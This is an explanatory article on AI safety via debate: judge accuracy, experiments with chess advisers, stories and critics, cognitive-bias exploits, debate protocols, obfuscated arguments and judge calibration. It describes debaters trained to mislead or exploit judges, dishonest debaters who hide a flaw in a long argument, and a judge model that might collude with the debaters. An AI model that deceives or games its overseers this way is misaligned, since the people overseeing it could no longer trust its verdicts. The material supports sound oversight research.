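The researchers also used the answer key to see which arrangements worked. Without it, they could still have noticed that Bob was winning almost every debate, or that Alice's solutions contained remarks from an imaginary judge. But if they had seen only the rewards, they would have thought training was succeeding in the comparison of two solutions and during the slow decline after the peak. Someone training debaters to give policy advice would have to choose the word limits, the instructions and the stopping point without being able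 to measure accuracy.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest starting with small models as debaters and judge, and using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of an answer key. This could reveal errors that the stronger model recognises but the weaker judge doesn't. It would not reveal errors that both models share, and it would not work for training the strongest available model, because there would be no stronger model to compare with.

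## How often do weak judges get debates right when the answer is known?

Researchers can measure a judge's reliability by holding debates on questions whose answers they already know. The judge decides who wins without seeing the answers, and the researchers then count how many verdicts are right.

A judge's accuracy in debates needs a baseline for comparison. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Researchers usually also measure the judge's accuracy unaided and after consultancy, where one AI system argues unopposed. Accuracy after consultancy depends on who picks the consultant's answer. Suppose the consultant knows the right answer to 80% of the questions and the judge always believes it. The judge is then right 50% of the time if the researchers assign the consultant the right answer on half the questions and a wrong one on the rest, but 80%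 of the time if the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. Debate is therefore compared with a lower baseline when the researchers assign the answers.

It also takes a lot of verdicts to measure accuracy well. If n judges give one verdict each and a proportion p of them are right, the margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 60 right verdicts out of 100, that is almost 10 percentage points either way.

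### Chess with lying advisers

In 2023 some members of the forum LessWrong tried a form of chess in which stronger players argue over the moves instead of playing them. Yudkowsky had suggested giving a weak player three stronger advisers, two of them liars, to see whether the player could make use of the advice. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 850, and the advisers were around 1550. Their opponent was a computer program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. By Elo's formula, Alex would have had about a 9% chance against it on his own.

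Alex won after two and a half hours of discussion in an online chat. He had judged each suggestion on its merits and avoided risky positions. But when Zane asked him who the honest adviser was, he gave a 70% probability to aphyer, one of the liars.

Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he could. On move 21 he talked Alex out of a queen move that Zane favoured by claiming that the queen might get trapped. He thought he had invented the danger, but a chess engine later showed that it was real. Zane had trouble getting good advice accepted. Near the end he recommended a simple winning sacrifice, but everyone was too suspicious to follow it.

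The second game went worse. The player was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation, and his advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com. On move 22, one of the liars told him to take a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out, so the player took the rook and lost his queen on the next move. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying.

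Alex won after trusting the wrong person, and the second player lost even after spotting a liar. Although the result of a chess game is beyond dispute, it also depends on the opponent and the clock, so it doesn't measure how well a player judged the advice.

Richard Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, avoided this problem by asking about single positions and using a chess engine as the answer key. He wrote both advisers' arguments himself. In one position, the honest adviser recommended a pawn move that left White the equivalent of two pawns ahead, and the liar recommended one that left White two pawns behind. A reader questioned both at length, chose the liar with 75% confidence and said afterwards that he would never have found the refutation in a real game. Each adviser answered only the questions it was asked and could not reply to the other. Willis thought that asking the honest adviser about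 the liar's main claims would have revealed the disagreement, though the reader might still have believed the wrong one.

Two games and a few readers can't show how often weak players judge correctly, and the liars were amateurs. But they do show how much harder judging becomes when nobody plays the moves out. On Willis's other position, the reader who later trusted the liar had found that he couldn't check lines of three or more moves for traps, so he had to go with the more persuasive adviser.

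### Stories the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments on debate used multiple-choice reading comprehension questions about long stories, which came with an answer key. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions of this kind. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge when they couldn't see the story.

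Hiding the story is a simple way to give the debaters more knowledge than the judge, but it also lets a debater help the judge just by quoting the right passage. The advantage of debate shrank when the judge could see the text, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* takes this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. In a dispute over a mathematical proof, a debater has no hidden text to quote, because the judge already has the whole proof but can't follow it.

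Also in 2024, a team led by Kenton extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried to find out what separates the successes from the failures. In their experiments a strong model, the proposer, answered a question. Another copy of that model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. Neither side had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The consultant in the comparison condition also argued for its own answer, which made it harder for debate to outperform. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles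 from a test called ARC-AGI-2.

Like the researchers who trained Alice and Bob, they used a measure that doesn't flatter a judge who accepts nearly everything. With *a* and *b* again standing for the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *c* and *d* for the wrong ones, two scores between 0 and 1 show how well it recognises right and wrong answers:

$$F_{\text{right}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

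The researchers averaged the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which average 0.41.

Debate raised this average in three of the five pairings:

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
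|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The first figure is sensitive to the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, consultancy did better and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

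In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stronger model doesn't always help as a critic. The large gpt-oss model solved more problems than the small one, but it was slightly worse at recognising wrong answers than the small one was on its own, so it couldn't help the judge.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, it had done so at least 78% of the time, with or without a critic. The small gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases after consultancy but only 16% to 31% after a debate, when it tended to just summarise the two opinions.

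This is a hypothesis based on five pairings, as the researchers say. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain part of the difference.

Where debate helped, it mostly helped the judge reject wrong answers. The judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often after debate than after consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Adding a second consultant who argued for the same answer didn't close the gap. Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, since the judge gave the same one 94% to 99% of the time after seeing only the opening statements.

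The judge's score was also within three points of the critic's. Debate therefore looks more like a second opinion from someone better informed than a contest that brings out the truth. It works well if the critic is trying to be right. Bob also started out trying to be right, but training taught him to attack everything. Nobody has yet tested whether the judges in this experiment would see through a critic like Bob.

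### People who start out wrong

A judge's opinion before the debate also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic airliners. Someone who thinks these never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half the judges began with a false general belief like this.

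The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a statement, with three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human judges were recruited online and split across five conditions. Among those who judged a debate alone, 41.3% picked the true statement before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, consistent with 38 and then 53 people out of 92. A change this large would be unlikely if the debate had made no difference (p = 0.028). Consultancy didn't help, with 51.3% right before and 48.8% after.

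These numbers are weaker evidence for debate than they appear. With 92 people, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points, so the judges may have done little better than chance after the debate. Their accuracy beforehand was also unusually low, and if some of them guessed both before and after the debate, it would have drifted back towards 50% without their learning anything. The gap between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could easily be chance in groups this small.

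The evidence is stronger when people from another condition are included, who read a debate before discussing it with other judges. In the combined group, 61.3% were right after the debate, which is harder to attribute to guessing. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 did better, with 74% right.

Discussion afterwards made no difference to the judges' accuracy, but taking a majority vote seemed to work better. When the researchers grouped the judges' individual answers, the majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

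AI judges answering the same questions gave mixed results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, but most of these models already knew the answers, so debates had little to correct. Gemma, a small model, is more worrying because it knew most of the answers before the debates but no longer got them right by the end.

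In another experiment, AI judges were given false beliefs in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before a debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because a model told to hold a belief may stick to it only to follow instructions.

In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. When Carro and colleagues mixed different models and gave them different personas, the first figure fell to 11.1% and the second rose to 27.8%. Copies of the same judge probably make many of the same mistakes, so a majority of them is weak evidence that an answer is right.

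### Rhetoric and the verdict

In those debates, both sides argued in their natural style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one side tries to exploit the judge. Language models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, before judges who hadn't read the story. Each debate had six turns, in which the sides described the scene, made their accusations and answered each other. Neither side could invent evidence.

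The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four techniques: repeatedly stressing a fact from its opening, using fallacies, writing in needlessly technical language or writing at greater length. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the real culprit and sometimes its opponent. With the four originals, this gave 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and got a small bonus if they named the culprit.

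To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues coded each debate as X = 1 if they had rewritten side A, −1 if they had rewritten side B, and 0 if neither. They then fitted

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \alpha + \beta X$$

Here α reflects how convincing A's case is without tricks, and β is the advantage a side gets from using them. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the original debate was evenly balanced, that side would win almost 59% of the time. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

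This effect comes from selected fallacies, not random ones. The researchers tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept only those that won over at least one judge and put off none. But training would select in a similar way on a far larger scale, so the choice seems reasonable for a test of judge exploitation.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the rewritten arguments. The researchers rewrote only one side's turns, so the other side's rebuttals still addressed the original, sound arguments instead of the fallacious ones that replaced them. The experiment would be worth repeating with an opponent who could point out the fallacy, and with both sides free to use the techniques, since two debaters trained by self-play would both learn them.

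### What a debater's rating measures

Researchers can use verdicts to rate debaters, much as chess organisers use results to rate players. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Each of four models debated every other model on 145 questions with no answer key, mostly moral dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating, 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 13, and the other two were below zero. By Elo's formula, the judge should prefer o3 to Claude Sonnet 4 in about 64% of their debates.

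The rating measures only how well a debater persuades Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a different judge might rank the four debaters differently.

With an answer key, researchers could give each debater two ratings, R_right for debates in which it defends the right answer and R_wrong for those in which it defends a wrong one. When the debater faces a copy of itself, the chance of a correct verdict is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{wrong}} - R_{\text{right}})/400}}$$

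Only the gap between the two ratings matters. Here are four invented debaters:

| Debater | R_right | R_wrong | Average | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1050 | 950 | 1000 | 64% |
| Strong, equally improved on both sides | 1300 | 1200 | 1250 | 64% |
| Strong, mostly improved at defending the truth | 1350 | 1150 | 1250 | 76% |
| Strong, mostly improved at defending falsehoods | 1200 | 1300 | 1250 | 36% |

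Each of the strong debaters would beat the weak one in roughly four out of five debates. The strong debaters can't be told apart by their average ratings alone, but replacing the weak debater with one of them could raise, lower or not change the judge's accuracy, depending on which one is used.

Experiments have found that judges can become either more or less accurate as AIs get better at persuading them. When Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, the judge became more accurate, and self-play had a similar but smaller effect in the 2024 experiment on short stories. But when Alice only had to convince the judge, she kept winning more approval while her answers got worse. A rating based on verdicts therefore measures skill at being right only where judges' accuracy rises with the rating, and checking this requires questions with known answers.

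Carro and colleagues had no answer key, so they compared the ratings a model got when it argued for its own view with those it got when it argued against it. To establish each model's views, they had asked it the same questions several times in different words before the debates, and kept only the questions on which every model gave consistent answers. This comparison matters for the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, because a debater assigned the wrong answer isn't lying if it believes that answer is right.

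All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, which the researchers take as support for the claim. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them or why, it found the ones that went against the writer's beliefs clearer and more relevant.

A simpler explanation may be the judge's own opinion. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever of them defended it, which suggests that its opinion often decided the verdict. If the judge and the debaters tended to share opinions, as models trained in similar ways might, a debater would win more often when arguing for its own view because the judge already agreed. When the debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the judge also favoured the second speaker in five of the six match-ups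 by more than chance would explain.

In 2025, the team didn't ask the judge for its own view before the debates, but it did ask the judges in its 2026 experiment. Asking beforehand on the moral questions would show whether debaters still do better when arguing for their own beliefs if the judge initially disagrees with them.

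## Can mechanical checks inside a debate replace the final score?

The judge's opinions matter less if the debaters narrow their disagreement to a question that a computer can decide or that anyone can settle by looking.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from software. Alice writes a large change to a program, and Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces through the function, and Bob objects to a step that relies on a code library. She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the program.

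### Quotations, tests and proofs

Verifying quotations is a fairly weak check. Software searches the source for the debater's exact words, which confirms only that the words appear there. If a medical report says "It would be wrong to conclude that the drug is safe for children," Alice can quote "the drug is safe for children" and pass the check. Bob can correct this by quoting the whole sentence. His job is harder if Alice quotes three successful trials in full from a review that lists twenty, because he then has to persuade the judge that the other seventeen matter more.

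In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. The dishonest debater often broke a physics problem down incorrectly and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The team later let debaters challenge whether a set of claims supported the answer, but the judge had to settle these challenges by opinion.

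The team also used quotations to hold debaters to their own words. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. The copy didn't know how the debate had gone since, so a liar risked contradicting itself, and the opponent could quote the contradiction. (Nobody can copy a person, so in one version a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.)

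Running a program on a test settles more, because it shows what the program does. Suppose Alice writes a function that should return the larger of two numbers, but it always returns the second. It passes the tests (2, 5) and (1, 9). Trying every pair of 32-bit whole numbers at a billion pairs a second would take nearly 600 years, but Bob only has to suggest (7, 3) to expose the error. A failed test can therefore end the debate, but if the program passes, Bob may still have missed a bad input. The debaters also have to agree on the right output. If Alice's program rounds 2.5 down to 2 and Bob thinks it should round up, running it again won't settle which of them is right.

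The strongest check is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A proof can cover every possible input, but Lean doesn't check whether the statement is the one people wanted proved. Suppose Alice proves that her sorting program always produces a list in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Somebody has to notice the omission by reading the statement, which is usually much easier than checking the proof.

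Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they concentrated on fuzzier reasoning. If Alice can write a complete formal proof, a proof checker can verify it without an opponent or a judge.

### Checking one step out of thousands

Most reasoning isn't formal enough to check in Lean. People may still be able to judge each step, but there may be far too many steps for anyone to read. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras look for a way to handle such cases with very little human judgement. They credit AlphaZero's success to how easy it is to verify the winner of a finished game, and they want long tasks that AI systems carry out in words to be similarly easy to verify.

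Drafting a law is one such task. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about the same research, mentions Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power through a few phrases in laws he had drafted. The legislators who passed the laws hadn't realised what the phrases did. Expert lawyers need a long time to check a whole law for such phrases, and training would require this check for every example.

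The basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the task, with its result.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier results that it uses.
3. The judge checks that step alone, which takes at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose the task has 10,000 steps. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong given the results before it, and Bob can find it by doing the task himself. If Alice has done every step correctly, Bob has no error to identify. The honest debater can therefore always win with little more work than the task itself requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Apart from a little bookkeeping, the judge's work doesn't grow with the task. The researchers call the protocol doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater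 and the judge.

Bob, the second debater, is essential because the methods for checking a single untrusted machine need an exact definition of every step. Computer scientists know how such a machine can convince a much weaker one that it has done a long calculation correctly, but the main theorems behind these methods fail when a black box, such as a person's judgement, supplies some of the answers.

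The researchers also have a version of the protocol for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method has a clear flaw. She has to estimate how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75%. If Bob thinks the estimate is wrong, he stops the debate and human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't object, the debaters use a random number to simulate one rater's answer and continue the debate from there. Both contribute to the number so that neither can rig it.

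The researchers prove that the honest debater wins this version at least 60% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. The proof assumes that small errors in the estimates don't build up too much. If no estimate is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ for some number K. The number of human ratings needed grows with K² but not with the length of the task.

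That number can still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version could probably manage with fewer, since proofs like this seldom aim for the smallest possible number. (The researchers also had Lean check a slightly different version of the theorem, but Lean can't check whether real raters behave as it assumes.)

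The protocol identifies which step to check, but people's opinions still decide whether that step is correct. If three quarters of raters would see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by saying 75%. The researchers leave open whether their results would hold if the human judgements were wrong on some questions.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Alice also has to write out the whole task in steps that a person could judge, which may be impractical. Suppose she solves a problem in 1,000 steps of her own, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. Alice could write only her own 1,000 steps and then explain the one that Bob challenges, for a total of 2,000, but this works only if Bob knows which step to challenge.

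Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Alice says it is prime and makes two claims: that it has no prime factor below some number X, and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which no known method can do for a number this large in a reasonable time.

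Alice can do something similar with any claim F that both debaters know is false. She picks another statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither of them can check. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but which one depends on A, so Bob has to guess. Whichever he picks, Alice can split it again using another uncertain statement. Barnes and Christiano show how to do this so that there is always exactly one false claim in the whole argument. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible final claims, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having reached the false one.

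In the prime-counting game, Bob had the same trouble if he didn't know the true counts. Here he knows the conclusion is wrong and still can't win. If a Go player is sure a winning move exists but can't find it, he loses and the score is still correct, but when a debater loses this way, the judge accepts a false answer.

Letting Bob say that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge would see a long argument in which nearly every step that anyone checked was right.

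In the RSA-2048 example, a judge might notice that Alice's argument depends on a search that nobody can carry out. Barnes and Christiano don't think it would defeat debate. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters on physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, using smaller claims that an honest debater could plausibly make.

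The honest arguments were long too. Two of them had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To rule for the honest side on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone new to the subject. But the project hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people might be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to check, or sturdy enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn them. If an argument has 1,024 claims and 256 of them would have to be false for its conclusion to fail, checking ten at random would find a false one about 94% of the time. If one false claim is enough, the same ten checks would find it about 1% of the time.

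*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another idea: Bob challenges Alice to solve similar problems whose answers he has planted. If she can't solve them, the judge has reason to doubt that she could have solved the originals. This works for only some kinds of problem.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

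In each round, Alice's reward is

$$\frac{s\,(v - p)}{\rho^{k}}$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and s is 1 if Alice says it is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. In the last round, v is 1 if the human judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, v comes from drawing answers to the smaller claims at random from Bob's own new probabilities and seeing whether they support the current claim. Bob therefore pays for contradicting himself. The number of rounds left is k, so the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. (Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with one drawn from Bob's first estimate.)

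Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, while maintaining that one of the ten is false and so the argument fails. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. She does no better by saying that 90% is too high, so Bob defeats the argument without finding the false claim.

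But a dishonest Bob could treat a sound argument the same way. If Alice has a correct proof with ten steps, he could give each step a 90% chance of being right and insist that one is wrong. He would be completely wrong about the proof, but Alice could show only a small error in his estimate for each step.

The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't hinge on small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. The paper's example is whether most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. Compare 30 such studies with a proof in 30 steps:

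| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Error rate per part that could always overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 studies support the drug | 5 of the 20 | 25% | 4 |
| A proof that needs all 30 steps | 1 of the 30 | 3.3% | 30 |

The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 64 debates for an argument as stable as the drug example and 27,000 for one as fragile as the proof.

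Under the main theorem, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every smaller claim herself and has a stable argument. If she lies, Bob can keep her average reward below that minimum, using computing power limited in proportion to hers. This second guarantee doesn't require stability. When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones, so it is less useful but no less safe. Both guarantees apply to the average over many questions, and the judge may still get any one of them wrong.

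An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left a mistake in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version. The theorem's limit on Bob's computing power still includes a factor of 8 for each smaller claim in a round. If Alice listed all 30 studies at once, those factors alone would multiply to about 10^27. Bob might need much less computing power than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

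### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in what they describe as the first complete implementation of prover-estimator debate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model, and larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

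Neither debater clearly learned anything. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's reward was mostly negative, and she behaved much like the original model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger took four days to train for only 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Bob's probabilities were close to 50%, even though he could read the passage.

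Guan and Hou conclude that training won't necessarily find the behaviour that the theory's incentives favour, and that this failure is structural and not a matter of scale. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. An Alice that can't break a claim into relevant parts doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but a more capable model might. They also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts from the stand-in judge among their limitations. They trained Bob by comparing his probability for each smaller claim with the larger models' answer, whereas the original protocol uses the judge only at the end.

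The experiment didn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments, because the debates were too short and none of them contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou suggest finding claims that software can check reliably and training Bob on those before letting the two debaters learn together.

### Questions with no known reduction

Mechanical checks can completely settle a dispute about whether a formal proof is valid, what a program does with a given input, or whether a document contains certain words, and they can settle part of many other disputes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could be required to prove all their mathematical claims in Lean and use probabilities for the rest. This would work well if every important argument were either formal or supported by plenty of separate evidence. But a plan for a rescue at sea might depend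 on twenty informal judgements that Lean can't check, and fail if any one of them is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano distinguish step-by-step reasoning from patterns learned through experience, and they think debate mainly helps to check the reasoning. A doctor who has seen thousands of X-rays may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis without being able to explain it in steps that a patient could verify. An AI system that learns in a similar way may have the right answer but no argument for it that the judge can check.

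Value judgements are harder still. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched how debate might help make an AI system safe, but only for questions about AI research that involve no value judgements. Even for these questions, it had to assume that human judgements would reward correct answers reliably enough.

Advice usually mixes facts with values. Suppose Alice tells someone to take a better-paid job in another city. Bob can catch any mistake she makes about the salary or the journey time by checking the contract and a timetable. But no known check can settle whether £8,000 a year is worth an extra hour of travelling every day. Alice and Bob could break that question down into what the money would buy and what the person would miss at home, but somebody would still have to weigh one against the other.

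## What can stand in for a score when nothing can be checked mechanically?

Researchers could look for reasons to trust a judge's verdict like those a patient may have to trust a doctor. The patient usually can't verify a diagnosis, but the doctor's earlier diagnoses may have turned out right, a specialist may agree, or the patient may get better.

### Good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what those reasons would have to show. UK AISI assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough, and calls this assumption "good human input".

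The assumption is that people's judgements have limited systematic error compared with reality, and that the AI model imitating those people during training has limited systematic error compared with their judgements. Random errors matter less because they should average out.

The researchers suggest trial debates to support the claim about people. They could compare the verdicts with known answers in mathematics, and in other subjects they could at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether the judges show known biases. But people who judge mathematics well might judge other subjects badly or have unknown biases, and it isn't clear how much systematic error would be too much.

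The main worry about the imitation judge is that it might misrepresent people on purpose, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. The researchers would test the judge to try to show that it can't do this, but they aren't sure the argument would work for a very capable judge.

They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of showing that an AI system trained by debate is safe. They hope to improve it by giving judges better tools, choosing judges carefully, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong. UK AISI also lists as an open problem whether training should give more weight to raters who express more confidence. That would help if confident raters are usually right, but a bias can make people both wrong and confident. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in methods of this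 kind.

### A record on similar questions

A judge is calibrated if, among the answers it rates 80% likely to be right, about 80% are right. Researchers can measure this on questions with an answer key and then correct for the judge's usual errors.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a simple correction for judges who only accept or reject answers. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of right answers, rejects a share q₀ of wrong ones, and accepts a share p of all answers, then the share of answers that are right is

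$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of a new batch, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, so about half the answers are right, but the formula doesn't identify which ones.

The formula works on new questions even if the share of right answers changes, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same, but training can change them. Suppose the debaters learn to exploit the judge, which now rejects only 40% of wrong answers. Half the answers are still right, but the judge accepts 75% of all answers. The formula, still using the old rates, estimates that 75% are right.

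In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give a sufficient condition for new questions to be similar enough to the old ones. The condition is that answers that look the same to the judge are equally likely to be right in both sets, and that every kind of case in the new set also occurs in the old one. The proportions can differ, because researchers can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. Two sets of questions about the same subject can easily fail to meet this condition.

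Afrin and Shihab prove that, without some such assumption, no method can guarantee a calibrated judge on questions that nobody has answered. Suppose a judge gives every answer in a new batch an 80% chance of being right, but the share that are actually right could be either 90% or 40%. The researchers would see the same questions and scores in both cases. The safest correction is to replace the 80% with 65%, which is 25 points off in either case.

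Afrin and Shihab also tested 13 AI judges on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarising conversations. A common correction fitted on one kind of task did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another. A simpler correction, fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task, did harm in 9%. Each test had only 24 questions. Nobody was trying to fool these judges, so debaters trained to win would probably make the problem worse.

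A remedy that relies on sixteen labelled answers is little use if nobody can label any. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes two stand-ins: questions that an expert can judge easily but a layperson can't, and research projects completed after the AI's training data ends. These would show whether debate helps a judge with difficult questions. But the paper notes that nobody can directly measure whether success carries over to a task they can't evaluate, so someone has to judge whether the stand-ins are similar enough to that task.

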